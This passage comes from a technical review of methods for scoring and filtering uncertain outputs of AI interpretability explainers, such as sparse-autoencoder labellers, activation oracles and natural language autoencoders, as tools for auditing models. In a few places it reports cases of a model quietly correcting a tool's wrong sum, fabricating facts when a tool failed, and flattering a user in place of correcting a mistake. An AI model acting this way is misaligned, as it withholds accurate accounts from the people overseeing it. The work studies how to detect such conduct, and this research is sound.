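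*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) turns each answer into a vector, groups vectors that lie close together and computes entropy over the groups. This avoids pairwise entailment checks but still requires a choice of how close vectors must be to share a group. Because related phrases tend to have similar vectors, "boats" and "sailing ships" could easily end up in the same group.

### Features with several meanings

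Entropy can be high because a neuron responds to more than one thing, not because the explainer is guessing. Suppose a neuron responds to both legal contracts and recipes, and the explainer labels it "contracts" five times, "recipes" four times and "lists" once. The most common label has a share of 0.5 and the entropy is 0.94 nats, so a strict threshold would withhold all the labels, even though a reader would learn more from seeing the top two than from seeing none.

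The same split could arise if the neuron has a single meaning and the explainer's answers alternate between two guesses. The entropy is identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking the texts that activate the neuron. If some of the strongest passages are contracts and the others are recipes, the explanation should include both labels, but if nearly all of them are contracts, the label "recipes" is wrong.

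Repeated labels can also fail to reveal a neuron's second meaning. If an explainer is given the neuron's contract and recipe examples together, it may label them all "structured text" on every run, which gives an entropy of zero. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeuronScope* that forcing a single description on such neurons tends to produce vague generalisations like this.

One way around this is to separate the texts before labeling them. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf et al., 2025) collects 1,000 passages that strongly activate a feature, sorts them into five clusters by the similarity of their sentence embeddings, and has a language model label each cluster from its 20 strongest passages. It then averages the similarity between all pairs of the five labels. A low average suggests that the feature has several meanings rather than one. One neuron in GPT-2 XL that earlier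 work had marked as possibly having one meaning received labels about quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

To test a label, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write texts that fit it and measured how well the feature's activation separated those texts from ordinary ones. On GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of the five labels reached an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.64 for a single label from an earlier method. This AUROC measures the quality of a label, not of a confidence score. The comparison favours the method that gets five attempts, and the average over all five labels was 0.65, about the same as the single label. When Kopf and colleagues sorted random sentences into random clusters and labelled those instead, the best of five still reached 0.68. The gap between 0.68 and 0.85 is better evidence that the clusters capture something real. On sparse autoencoder features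 from a Gemma model, the best of five scored 0.54, little better than chance.

NeuronScope instead splits a neuron's explanation into separate meanings. A language model drafts a description that includes every plausible pattern, and another step breaks the draft into single conditions. NeuronScope then groups conditions with similar meanings and revises each group's label to better predict the neuron's activations. It found about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and between two and three in two smaller models. Revising the labels raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested. That comparison holds the groups fixed, so it supports revising the labels but does not show that the number of meanings is right.

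Meng and colleagues took the opposite approach with SAEVerbalizer's training data, instructing a judge model to reject any feature whose strongest activations mix unrelated meanings. The explainer therefore has no training examples where the right answer is two labels. When such an explainer's answers split consistently between two groups of labels, it is worth checking the labels against the texts before withholding the explanation.

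### First-token entropy and self-similarity

*Self-explaining SAE features*, a 2024 research post, had earlier applied entropy to an explainer without repeated answers. The researchers asked Gemma 2B for the meaning of the word "X" and replaced the activation at "X" with a sparse autoencoder direction multiplied by a scale. At low scales the model gave contradictory explanations, and at high scales it gave generic ones, such as a phrase "used to refer to something specific." The best scale varied between features, so the researchers looked for a way to choose it automatically.

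Their first score was the entropy of the probability distribution over the first token of the explanation:

H₁ = −Σ P(t | prompt, f) log P(t | prompt, f)

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary, and f is the inserted feature. Computing H₁ takes only one forward pass (a single run of the model over the prompt). H₁ often had a local minimum at a scale between 30 and 50, frequently where the explanation was best, and it rose as the explanations became generic. But its lowest value overall usually came at smaller scales, and sometimes at zero, where the prompt contains no information about the feature. Low entropy there shows only that the model is sure how to begin its sentence.

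The second score, *self-similarity*, is the cosine similarity between the inserted direction and the model's activation at layer 16 on the last token of the prompt. It measures how much of the direction remains when the answer begins. It kept rising as the scale increased past its best value, so it could not be used alone to choose the scale either. A weighted difference of the two normalised scores ranked the best scale in its top three much more often than either score did alone.

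The researchers also used self-similarity to flag features that were hard to explain. If a feature's highest self-similarity across all scales was low, they treated its explanation as a likely failure, but this produced errors in both directions. A feature for references from "the first" to "the second" scored low although its explanations caught part of its meaning, while a feature for "Sara" and "trace" scored high although its explanations were wrong. Typical values also differed between layers, so each layer needed its own threshold.

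The evidence for accuracy is weak. Llama 70B compared the explanations with existing labels for half the features of one layer, after the researchers had removed features with low self-similarity. The two agreed for about 51% of features when Llama was given explanations at all 32 scales, and 54% when it was given the top three. The researchers then judged 100 of the disagreements. Under a lenient standard, only the new explanation was right in 33 cases and only the existing label in 9. Under a stricter standard, the counts were 20 and 21. Much of the difference came from explanations that described a word's meaning without naming the word, as with a feature that activates on "compile". GPT-3.5 had written the existing labels from a handful of passages, so they were a weak baseline. None of these tests measured how well entropy or self-similarity separates right explanations from wrong ones.

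A more recent paper, *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), uses entropy to describe the feature rather than the explainer. It looks at the output tokens that a feature makes more likely. Low entropy means that the feature strongly promotes a few tokens. The paper treats this, together with two measures of how similar those tokens are, as a sign that the feature has a clear meaning. This could help decide which features are worth labelling, but it cannot show whether a particular label is right.

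### Predicting entropy from one forward pass

Computing semantic entropy takes about ten answers per question. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) tried to predict it from a single activation of the answering model. They used a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on activations, in this case a logistic regression. For each training question, they recorded the model's activation, sampled ten answers at temperature 1 and computed the count version of semantic entropy. They split the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups at the cut-off that made entropy within each group as uniform as possible, and trained the probe to tell the groups apart. Training doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because the labels depend only on how much the model's sampled answers disagree.

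The probes separated high from low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. They worked nearly as well on the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. Kossen and colleagues also gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each question. Accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although its training data had included no such passages.

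Predicted entropy is useful here only if it also predicts errors. On question sets like those used in training, the entropy probes predicted errors about as well as probes trained directly on whether answers were correct. On unfamiliar sets they did better, by 2 to 11 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100) depending on the model. They did not do as well as semantic entropy computed from ten sampled answers.

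Nobody appears to have published such a probe for an explainer, though the method would transfer easily. A researcher could label 2,000 of a layer's sparse autoencoder directions ten times each, train a probe on the explainer's activations, and use it to score the remaining directions with one forward pass each instead of ten labels.

The main risk is that the probe learns something easier than uncertainty. One of Kossen and colleagues' question sets contained many yes-or-no questions, which have low entropy because they have few possible answers. They suspect that the probe scored well there partly by recognising the type of question. Pishehvar and colleagues found a similar problem with sampled entropy. On artificial arithmetic problems, entropy predicted a model's mistakes well, but multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations did just as well without running a model. On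 GSM8K, however, entropy had an AUROC of 0.871 and clearly beat their measure of difficulty. For an explainer, a comparable baseline could use only the layer number and the type of question, since accuracy can vary greatly with both.

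## Withholding single claims in long explanations

The agreement share and entropy suit short answers, which match or differ as a whole. A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into text and learns by rebuilding the activation from that text. It writes several paragraphs, so two samples are unlikely to match throughout, even if the explainer is fairly consistent. If each claim in a sample has an independent 80% chance of reappearing in another sample, all the claims reappear 26% of the time for a six-claim explanation and 7% of the time for a twelve-claim one. Nearly every explanation then looks inconsistent, and a threshold on the whole text withholds true claims along with false ones.

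The alternative is to score each claim separately. The idea goes back to SelfCheckGPT (2023), which looks for invented facts in a language model's text by comparing the text with other samples from the same model.

### Counting support for each claim

The program samples k explanations of one activation, and a language model splits each sample into claims that can be true or false on their own. For a claim c from sample i, the support is the fraction of the other samples that back it up:

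s(c) = (1/(k − 1)) · Σ 1[sample j supports c], summed over every j ≠ i

The reader sees only the claims whose support reaches a threshold. As an invented example, suppose an explainer describes an activation five times, and the first description makes the four claims below.

| Claim in sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 | Sample 5 | Support | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text is about a ferry service | supports | supports | supports | supports | 1.00 | yes |
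| Bad weather has stopped the sailings | supports | supports | supports | silent | 0.75 | yes |
| The text is a notice to passengers | supports | silent | supports | silent | 0.50 | yes |
| The ship is called *Morning Star* | contradicts | contradicts | silent | contradicts | 0.00 | no |

No two samples make exactly the same claims, so the agreement share of the whole text is 0.2, the lowest possible with five samples. When the program applies a threshold of 0.75 to each claim, it tells the reader that bad weather has stopped a ferry service. It withholds the invented name, but also the true claim about the notice.

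That loss comes from counting a sample that doesn't address a claim as not supporting it. Samples 3 and 5 don't include the kind of text, perhaps only for lack of room. If the program left such samples out of the count, the notice would have a support of 1.00. But so would any claim that was repeated in one other sample and not addressed in the rest, so this rule needs a minimum number of samples that address the point.

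Like the agreement share, support tends to be higher for general claims, and it doesn't filter out guesses that are repeated across samples. If an engine fault had stopped the sailings, several samples might still give the weather as the cause, because it usually is.

Checking twelve claims against nine other samples takes 108 comparisons, in addition to generating the samples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the length of an explanation at about 500 tokens, so ten samples of one activation come to about 5,000 tokens.

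### How often natural language autoencoders confabulate

Published measurements compare an explanation's claims with the text that produced the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract the checkable claims from explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations and judge whether each was true and how specific it was. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that 64% of the claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of those naming an entity and 24% of those giving a detail. The false claims were usually related to the text. For example, the autoencoder named a chronicle that was not mentioned in a passage about Korean historical records.

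*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter procedure on open models. Its judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported, and must quote the source when it labels a claim supported or contradicted. It skips predictions about later text and claims about the model's hidden computation. Across the four autoencoders that Anthropic released, between 76% and 93% of the assessed claims were contradicted or unsupported when no filter was applied.

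The explanations still carried a lot of information. A judge that saw only the explanation answered questions about the source text, such as its topic or tense, with 79% to 86% accuracy, and picked the true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. An explanation can therefore convey the gist of a text while getting most of the details wrong, which is a reason to filter individual claims instead of whole explanations.

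The studies disagree about whether training makes false claims more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models with the original recipe, and false claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Zhang and Turner trained an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B on a fifth of the usual number of documents. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the truth of its claims, and their average score fell from 21% before reinforcement learning to 7.6% after it. The studies used different target models, judges and texts, which may explain the disagreement.

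There was some reason to expect training to help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim from an explanation damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, although the effect was noisy. But another experiment by Zhang and Turner shows that this pressure can be weak. Before reinforcement learning, both halves of an autoencoder learn from summaries that a Claude model writes. Zhang and Turner asked for false summaries instead. The resulting autoencoder's claims had an average truth score of only 0.7%, yet it explained 68% of the variance in the activations, compared with 70% for the normal one. It may have done so well because the false summaries usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of normal summaries, which describes the last token, reached 67%.

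### Recurrence as a sign of truth

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether claims that recur across token positions, rather than across samples, are more likely to be true. They ran the autoencoder on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token also appeared at the nine earlier positions. Recurring claims were more likely to be true. The researchers use this as a rule of thumb for reading explanations, not as a filter with a threshold. Some of the effect may come from specificity, since themes are more often true than details and presumably also recur more. Testing whether recurrence predicts truth beyond this effect would require comparing claims of the same kind, such as named entities that do and do not recur.

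Repetition across positions is also a different kind of evidence from repetition across samples. Neighbouring tokens have different activations, so a claim can fail to recur because it is true of only one token. In one case that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied, a tool returned a wrong answer to a sum, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported the right answer without mentioning the discrepancy. Deception appeared in the explanations only at the token where the model gave its answer, which the researchers took to mean that the model was registering the discrepancy at that moment. A filter that required the claim to appear at several positions would have removed it.

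Some information persists across many positions. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had a target model invent facts when a tool failed. Explanations were about equally likely to mention the invention anywhere in the invented passage. But in the secret-word game, explanations mentioned the word far more often at the start of the model's turn than elsewhere. An auditor would have to know which kind of information to expect before treating a claim's absence from neighbouring tokens as evidence against it.

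None of these papers appears to test recurrence across repeated samples of the same activation, or across layers. Bazzani and Mossing collected explanations from several positions in a document to infer facts such as the writer's native language, but they told the judge to count claims with the same meaning as one, which discards the count that a support score needs. They also built an autoencoder that produces a single explanation from 28 layers together, so there are no separate explanations for each layer to compare.

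In their fabrication test, which comes closest, they sampled 48 explanations for each invented passage and measured the fraction that indicated fabrication. On honest transcripts, about 1% of explanations did so. If these false alarms were independent, three or more would occur in 48 samples only about 1% of the time, so support from three samples (0.06) could be strong evidence. False alarms probably cluster on particular transcripts, which would weaken that evidence. Still, a claim that the explainer hardly ever makes without cause needs much less support than a claim about a common theme, and a single threshold for all claims would not account for this difference.

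High rates of confabulation make filtering harder. Suppose 20% of claims are true, and a filter keeps 70% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. Of every 1,000 claims, it keeps 140 true ones and 80 false ones, a selective risk of 36%. To lower the risk to about 10% while keeping the same share of true claims, it would have to keep only 2% of the false ones.

The published rates are also limited to claims about the source text, such as whether it mentions a Korean king, which a reader who has the text can check without drawing more samples. An auditor most needs a filter for claims that can't be checked this way, such as a claim that the model suspects it is being tested. Recurrence might work equally well for these claims, but there is no evidence on this yet.

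### Training explainers to make fewer false claims

A filter would have less to remove if the explainer confabulated less. Lek and colleagues argue that the original training objective ignores some of the information in an explanation. The reconstructor has to guess a single activation, and its best guess depends only on the average of the activations that fit the text. All vectors have length 1, so the lowest expected loss for an explanation z is

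2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is that average. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. An explanation that rules out up and down halves the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do. The loss is 2 with or without the explanation, so the explanation earns no reward.

Their alternative, *Flow-NLA*, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation together with the explanation and trains it to remove the noise. The copy is x = a·h + b·ε, where h is the activation after a fixed rescaling, ε is random noise and a² + b² = 1. The text now helps by excluding activations that the noisy copy leaves open. The reward for an explanation is

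R = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂(x, λ, z)‖² dλ

Here ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise, and λ = log(a²/b²) ranges from −8 (nearly pure noise) to 8 (nearly clean). In the example with four directions, the explanation that narrows the possibilities to left and right scores about 0.69 nats higher than an uninformative one.

The table shows the percentage of claims that Lek and colleagues' judge found contradicted or unsupported, then the accuracy of a judge answering questions about the text using only the explanation.

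| Target model | Anthropic's release | Original recipe, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 / 79.4 | 83.7 / 79.7 | 71.9 / 80.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 / 84.7 | 77.8 / 84.2 | 60.8 / 83.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3 / 77.5 | 72.8 / 78.4 |

Flow-NLA lowered the rate of false or unsupported claims by 9 to 17 points compared with the retrained originals, with almost no loss of accuracy on these questions. For two of the three target models, the explanations became slightly worse at predicting whether the model would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification. Most claims still failed the check, and the reward does not test whether a claim is true. Lek and colleagues caution that differences in how they ran the models make it hard to attribute the results to the new objective alone.

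Bazzani and Mossing trained autoencoders for Qwen3-8B for 500 iterations, then for 50 more with an added reward that directly targets truth. Claude Opus 4.8 receives the source text and four continuations sampled from it, and scores each explanation from 1 to 9 for accuracy. Specific correct claims raise the score most, false claims lower it most, and claims about the model's inner state don't affect it. The score accounts for about half of the variation in the total reward.

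To measure the effect of the extra training, the researchers took one explanation from each of 1,000 documents and calculated the fraction of its checkable claims about the text that were correct. The training raised this fraction substantially. The main drawback was that the explanations less often named a concept that the researchers had inserted into the activations. The measured gain may be overstated, because the same model judged the claims in both training and evaluation, and an explainer can learn what a particular judge accepts.

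When Bazzani and Mossing applied a penalty for false claims throughout training, the explanations became vague. For a notice about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the ordinary autoencoder's explanation had included made-up connections to Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The supervised autoencoder's explanation described an academic event in a "likely university setting", which is true but of little use to an auditor. The short final phase mostly avoided this problem, raising the judge's vagueness score only from 3.2 to 3.6. A filter based on support could also make explanations vague if it removes details and leaves the themes, so its error rate should be read alongside a measure of how informative the remaining claims are.

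### Comparing how the claims connect

Counting how many samples support each claim ignores how an explanation links the claims. Suppose two samples both state that a user made a mistake, that the model detected it and that the model praised the user's work. In the first sample, the model gives praise to avoid correcting the mistake. In the second, it gives praise because the prompt contains a request for encouragement, regardless of the mistake. Both samples support all three claims, but an auditor looking for flattery would draw opposite conclusions from them.

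*Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations* (Da, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures disagreement over such links in models' explanations of their own answers. The model lists the sub-questions it needs to settle, answers each one, and arranges the results in a graph that runs from the question to the final answer. It repeats this several times, and a program computes the distance between each pair of graphs, defined as the minimum total weight of the edits that turn one into the other. Replacing a step has more weight the further apart the two steps are in meaning, and deleting a step has more weight if it differs from the rest of its graph. The uncertainty score is the variance of these distances. Variance is an odd choice because it is zero when all the graphs differ from one another by the same large amount. The average distance would capture that disagreement.

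The graphs also show which steps lie on no path to the answer. Claim counting would treat a background fact as well supported if the model included it every time, even when the conclusion didn't depend on it.

Da and colleagues compared their graph score with how much each model relied on its stated reasoning, which they estimated by cutting the reasoning short and checking whether the answer stayed the same. A good uncertainty score should correlate negatively with this reliance. Across five models and two question sets, the correlations ranged from −0.43 to 0.12. In eight of the ten combinations of model and question set, the graph score did better than matching individual steps between explanations, the method closest to counting claims. It was the best of the five methods in only six combinations, although the paper describes it as consistently better.

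The two smaller models, Phi4 and Llama3-8b, often failed to produce a valid graph, and Da and colleagues partly blame this for those models' weaker results. An activation oracle trained mainly on short answers might have the same difficulty. Natural language autoencoders usually write separate observations about a text, with few links between them to compare. The method would best suit an explainer's answers that describe, in several connected steps, why a target model did something.

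## Other signals of confidence and how they compare with resampling

Drawing twenty answers to every question takes a lot of compute, and a single run of the explainer contains some information about its confidence. The explainer assigns a probability to every token it writes, and an experimenter can also ask it how sure it is. Torrielli and colleagues compared the agreement share with four confidence scores of these kinds on the secret-word game.

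### Four scores that need no resampling

To compute the *token probability*, a program finds the answer word in the oracle's greedy answer and multiplies the probabilities of that word's tokens. If the oracle writes "The secret word is moon", and the tokens "mo" and "on" have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, the score is 0.45. The oracle could also have written "Moon" or "the moon", and each form takes some of the probability. Torrielli and colleagues therefore expected the score to be too low, and they found that it was too low on both Qwen oracles.

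To get a *written number*, the experimenter asks the oracle after its greedy answer, "On a scale of 0 to 100, how confident are you?" and divides the reply by 100. The oracle still receives the target model's activations while it replies. The number is informative only if the oracle can tell how uncertain its answer is and express that in its reply.

*Label scoring* asks the same question but computes the oracle's probability of replying with each of five labels, from "very low" to "very high", instead of letting it write freely. It then rescales the five probabilities to sum to one and takes the probability of "very high" as the confidence. This was the most likely label on nearly every question, so the oracle's choice of label would reveal almost nothing. But "very high" might have a probability of 0.95 after one answer and 0.5 after another, and the score keeps that difference. On all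 four oracles, two other ways of computing confidence from the labels ranked the answers slightly better but were less well calibrated.

*Candidate scoring*, which Torrielli and colleagues call forced choice, requires a list of possible answers. The program computes the probability P(w) that the oracle would answer with each word w on the list, and divides it by the total for the list:

c(w) = P(w) / Σ P(v), summed over all 20 candidates v

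The word with the highest score becomes the answer, and its score is the confidence. The oracle does not write anything.

### Results on four oracles

Each cell below gives accuracy, ECE (lower is better) and AUROC (higher is better), in that order. The agreement share uses twenty samples at temperature 1.0.

| Score | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate scoring | 64.6% / 0.078 / 0.940 | 53.3% / 0.080 / 0.936 | 59.0% / 0.090 / 0.922 | 55.0% / 0.131 / 0.959 |
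| Agreement share | 40.2% / 0.057 / 0.829 | 22.5% / 0.147 / 0.851 | 21.9% / 0.177 / 0.724 | 42.9% / 0.134 / 0.887 |
| Token probability | 41.4% / 0.255 / 0.840 | 23.4% / 0.131 / 0.835 | 21.7% / 0.037 / 0.666 | 43.3% / 0.151 / 0.905 |
| Label scoring | 41.4% / 0.425 / 0.812 | 23.2% / 0.069 / 0.778 | 21.7% / 0.181 / 0.635 | 43.3% / 0.088 / 0.813 |
| Written number | 41.4% / 0.582 / 0.516 | 23.4% / 0.753 / 0.404 | 21.7% / 0.783 / 0.500 | 43.3% / 0.562 / 0.531 |

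Candidate scoring ranked answers best on every oracle, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.72 to 0.89 for the agreement share. Torrielli and colleagues redrew the words, prompts and questions at random 1,000 times. Candidate scoring beat the agreement share in every redraw and token probability in at least 98% of them. On every oracle, at least 90% of the most confident half of its answers were correct.

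Part of that last result comes from accuracy rather than better ranking. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B was right on 22% of questions in free text, so at most 44% of the top half could be correct, even with a perfect confidence score. For Gemma-3-27B, the most accurate oracle in free text, the limit is about 87%. An auditor who needs 90% accuracy from these oracles has to accept coverage below one half or find a list of candidates.

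The written number had an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.53, so it was useless for deciding what to withhold. On Gemma-2-9B, the oracle wrote "100" for nearly every question. On Qwen3.6-27B, the number averaged higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Torrielli and colleagues attribute this to chat models' tendency to express high confidence whatever the evidence. Label scoring uses the same question and does much better, so the oracle's probabilities must contain information about its uncertainty that is missing from its written reply.

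Token probability performed about as well as the agreement share. It ranked answers better on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-27B and worse on the other two oracles, but its calibration varied more, from an ECE of 0.037 on Gemma-2-9B to 0.255 on Qwen3-8B. The calibration of label scoring varied even more, with the lowest ECE of the five on both 27B oracles but an ECE of 0.425 on Qwen3-8B. Without labelled answers, an auditor would not know which of these cases applied to a new oracle.

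The scores also differ in cost and in what the auditor needs to have.

| Score | Work per question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate scoring | Scoring 20 short answers, no generation | A complete list of possible answers; token probabilities |
| Agreement share | 20 generations | Only the text of the answers |
| Token probability | 1 generation | Token probabilities |
| Label scoring | 1 generation, then scoring 5 labels | Token probabilities |
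| Written number | 1 generation and a short reply | Only the text of the answers |

Token probability is a good choice for an auditor who has no list and only wants to read the most reliable answers first, because it ranks answers about as well as resampling with one twentieth of the generations. Resampling is worth the extra generations when the score has to match the chance that an answer is correct, or when the explainer is a commercial model that returns only text. The first advantage shrinks if labelled answers are available, because rescaling the token probability then gives similar calibration. Resampling also suits longer explanations, because a label such as "expressions of apology" has many paraphrases, and the probability of any one wording is a poor guide to the probability of its meaning.

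### Competition between possible answers

In free text, nearly all the oracles' wrong answers named none of the twenty secret words. They wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing, and often took the word from the question they were asked. The invented probabilities below show how such answers can hide a correct one when the secret word is "moon".

| Answer | Probability in free text | Probability among the candidates |
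|---|---|---|
| secret | 0.50 | – |
| password | 0.20 | – |
| other words not on the list | 0.10 | – |
| moon | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| snow | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| the other 18 candidates | 0.04 | 0.20 |

In twenty samples, the most common answer will usually be "secret", with a share of about 0.5. This answer is wrong, and a threshold of 0.6 withholds it while a threshold of 0.4 shows it to the reader. No threshold returns "moon", although the oracle assigns it three times the probability of any other candidate. Candidate scoring returns "moon" by removing the generic words.

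This happened often in the experiment. When the greedy answer named none of the twenty candidate words, candidate scoring found the right one in 32% to 48% of cases, depending on the oracle. Dropping generic words before counting the samples would recover some of these answers without a list. But on 44% to 64% of questions, the secret word appeared in none of the twenty samples. Candidate scoring still found it in 23% to 30% of those cases, compared with 5% for random guessing from the list. So on 10% to 18% of all questions, the oracle could identify the answer from a list but never produced it in twenty samples. Jakkli and colleagues had suspected something similar from a multiple-choice test with 15 samples.

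Torrielli and colleagues explain the gain by *surface form competition*, a term from research on multiple-choice questions. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) noted that different wordings of one concept, such as "computer" and "PC", share a limited amount of probability. If only "computer" is on the list of choices, the probability of "PC" isn't counted, and a wrong choice may score higher than the right one. Their correction reweights each choice by how likely it is in that kind of task before the model sees the particular question.

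The oracles' problem is a little different, because "secret" is not another wording of "moon". Grouping answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, would combine "computer" with "PC" but not "secret" with "moon". Holtzman and colleagues' correction could still help. An experimenter could divide the probability of "moon" by its probability when the oracle gets the same question without activations, which would offset any general preference for common words. Torrielli and colleagues' candidate scoring does not include this step.

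*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a condition under which other wordings cannot change the winner. If the probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the two leading choices, the leader would win even if all of that probability went to the second choice. In the invented example, the probability outside the list is 0.80 and the gap is only 0.08, so other wordings could change the winner. Moving more probability onto the listed choices also does not always make a model more accurate, so the gain on the secret-word game may be larger than an auditor would see on other questions.

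A greater limitation is that candidate scoring needs a list of candidates, and an auditor looking for a hidden objective usually doesn't know what to put on it. The method always returns one of the candidates, even if none is right. Suppose the hidden word is "glass", which is not on the list. If the oracle gives "salt" a probability of 0.0008 and the other candidates 0.0002 in total, rescaling gives "salt" a confidence of 0.8. Checking the list's total probability before rescaling might expose such a case, but that total can also be low when the right word is on the list, because the oracle puts so much probability on generic words.

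### Stated and probed uncertainty in earlier work

Models' stated confidence had also failed as a signal in an earlier study. Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, asked three OpenAI models to answer maths and common-sense questions, explain their answers and state their confidence in the explanation. The models either scored the importance of each word in the question or wrote out their reasoning. Across both kinds of explanation and five sets of questions, their stated confidence averaged 94.46% and varied little.

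Their alternative was to *probe* the model, measuring how much the explanation changed when they changed the input or the sampling. They paraphrased each question in ten ways, or sampled five explanations of the original question at a temperature of 1. For word scores, they counted how many of the three most important words kept the same rank. For written reasoning, they used an entailment model to match the steps of one explanation with those of another. Probing is close to the agreement share, except that it compares each new explanation with the original one instead of the most common one.

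Explanations of correct answers were more consistent on average, but the evidence is weak. In an appendix, Tanneru and colleagues test the difference for written reasoning in 20 combinations of model, question set and probing method, with 100 questions in each set. Only four differences are significant at the 5% level, all for InstructGPT on maths problems. They also report that consistent explanations tend to be more faithful. But for written reasoning they could measure faithfulness only for a whole question set, so the comparison rests on five averages and could not show which explanations within a set to withhold.

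Torrielli and colleagues tried a form of probing that suits activation oracles, in which they injected the same activation at five strengths, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the normal strength, and took the greedy answer at each. They used the share of the most common answer as the confidence. Its AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.76 on three oracles and at chance on Gemma-2-9B. Three ordinary samples at a suitable temperature ranked answers better on all four oracles.

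### Letting the explainer decline

An explainer could also judge its own explanations inadequate, but the usual prompts don't give it that option. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) tell their explainer not to list possible explanations and to end every response with an explanation in a fixed format. Their prompt has no option for passages with no common pattern. They expect features with such passages to receive poor explanations, which a later test should detect.

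Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, do invite the explainer to report a problem. They studied a small adapter that gives a language model better reasoning skills, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the adapter's activations. For each feature, GPT-5 mini reads the 64 passages with the strongest activations and writes a description of at most ten words. The prompt tells it to note when there is no clear single explanation. In the same response, it grades the feature:

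- 0 if the feature has one specific meaning that fits every passage
- 1 if the description is broad or the passages are noisy, but all of them still fit
- 2 if some passages do not fit, which suggests several meanings

It gave a grade of 0 to 62% of the sparse autoencoder features and a grade of 1 to another 22%, which leaves about 16% that a reader might want to withhold. Only 22% of the adapter's own directions received a grade of 0.

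This grade is limited because the explainer wrote its description to fit the same passages it uses for grading. A description can fit 64 strong activations and still fail on weaker ones. Ward and colleagues themselves suspect that such automated methods often miss a feature's true role. Meng and colleagues instead used a separate judge to filter the features in their training data, and instructed it to be cautious about vague labels such as "things" or "terms". A separate judge avoids the bias of a model grading its own description, though it may miss similar errors.

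Inviting a model to decline can also make it decline too often, though the evidence comes from question answering, not from explainers. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three commercial models 1,000 true-or-false logic questions. When the prompt also offered "Unknown", the models chose it for 34.5% of the questions, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points. When the researchers asked the declined questions again without that option, the models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

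Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Triangular" produced nearly as many abstentions. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for its uncertainty.

Ling and colleagues treat these abstentions as a bias, but the extra option still worked as a filter. The models were right on about 79% of the questions without it. When they had the option, they answered about 65% of the questions and were right on about 91% of those. Users can't adjust this trade-off, whereas they can set a threshold on a numerical score according to how serious an error would be.

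Resampling would not remove the bias. When the researchers repeated the questions that a model had declined, the model declined all three times in 66% of cases, compared with 8% expected from independent draws. "Unknown" would therefore often have a high agreement share. The effect almost disappeared on ordinary multiple-choice questions with four answers and was weaker in larger Gemma models, so it is hard to predict how an explainer writing free text would behave. An experimenter could test this by giving an explainer the option to decline, then removing that option and checking the labels it writes for the features it had declined.

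### Testing the explanation on new texts

The *detection score* checks a feature's label against texts that the explainer has not seen. A judge model reads the label and a new text, without seeing the activations, and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in the text. The score is the fraction of correct predictions over a set of texts C:

D = (1/|C|) · Σ 1[ŷ(c) = y(c)], summed over every text c in C

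Here y(c) is 1 if the feature is active in text c and 0 if it isn't, and ŷ(c) is the judge's prediction. Paulo and colleagues used 100 texts that activate the feature, with ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that don't, so guessing scores 0.5. When the two groups differ in size, researchers often average the accuracies on the two groups, as in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

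A threshold on the score can be used to filter out unreliable explanations. For example, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) excludes poor feature labels from its word analysis by keeping only those that score above 0.7.

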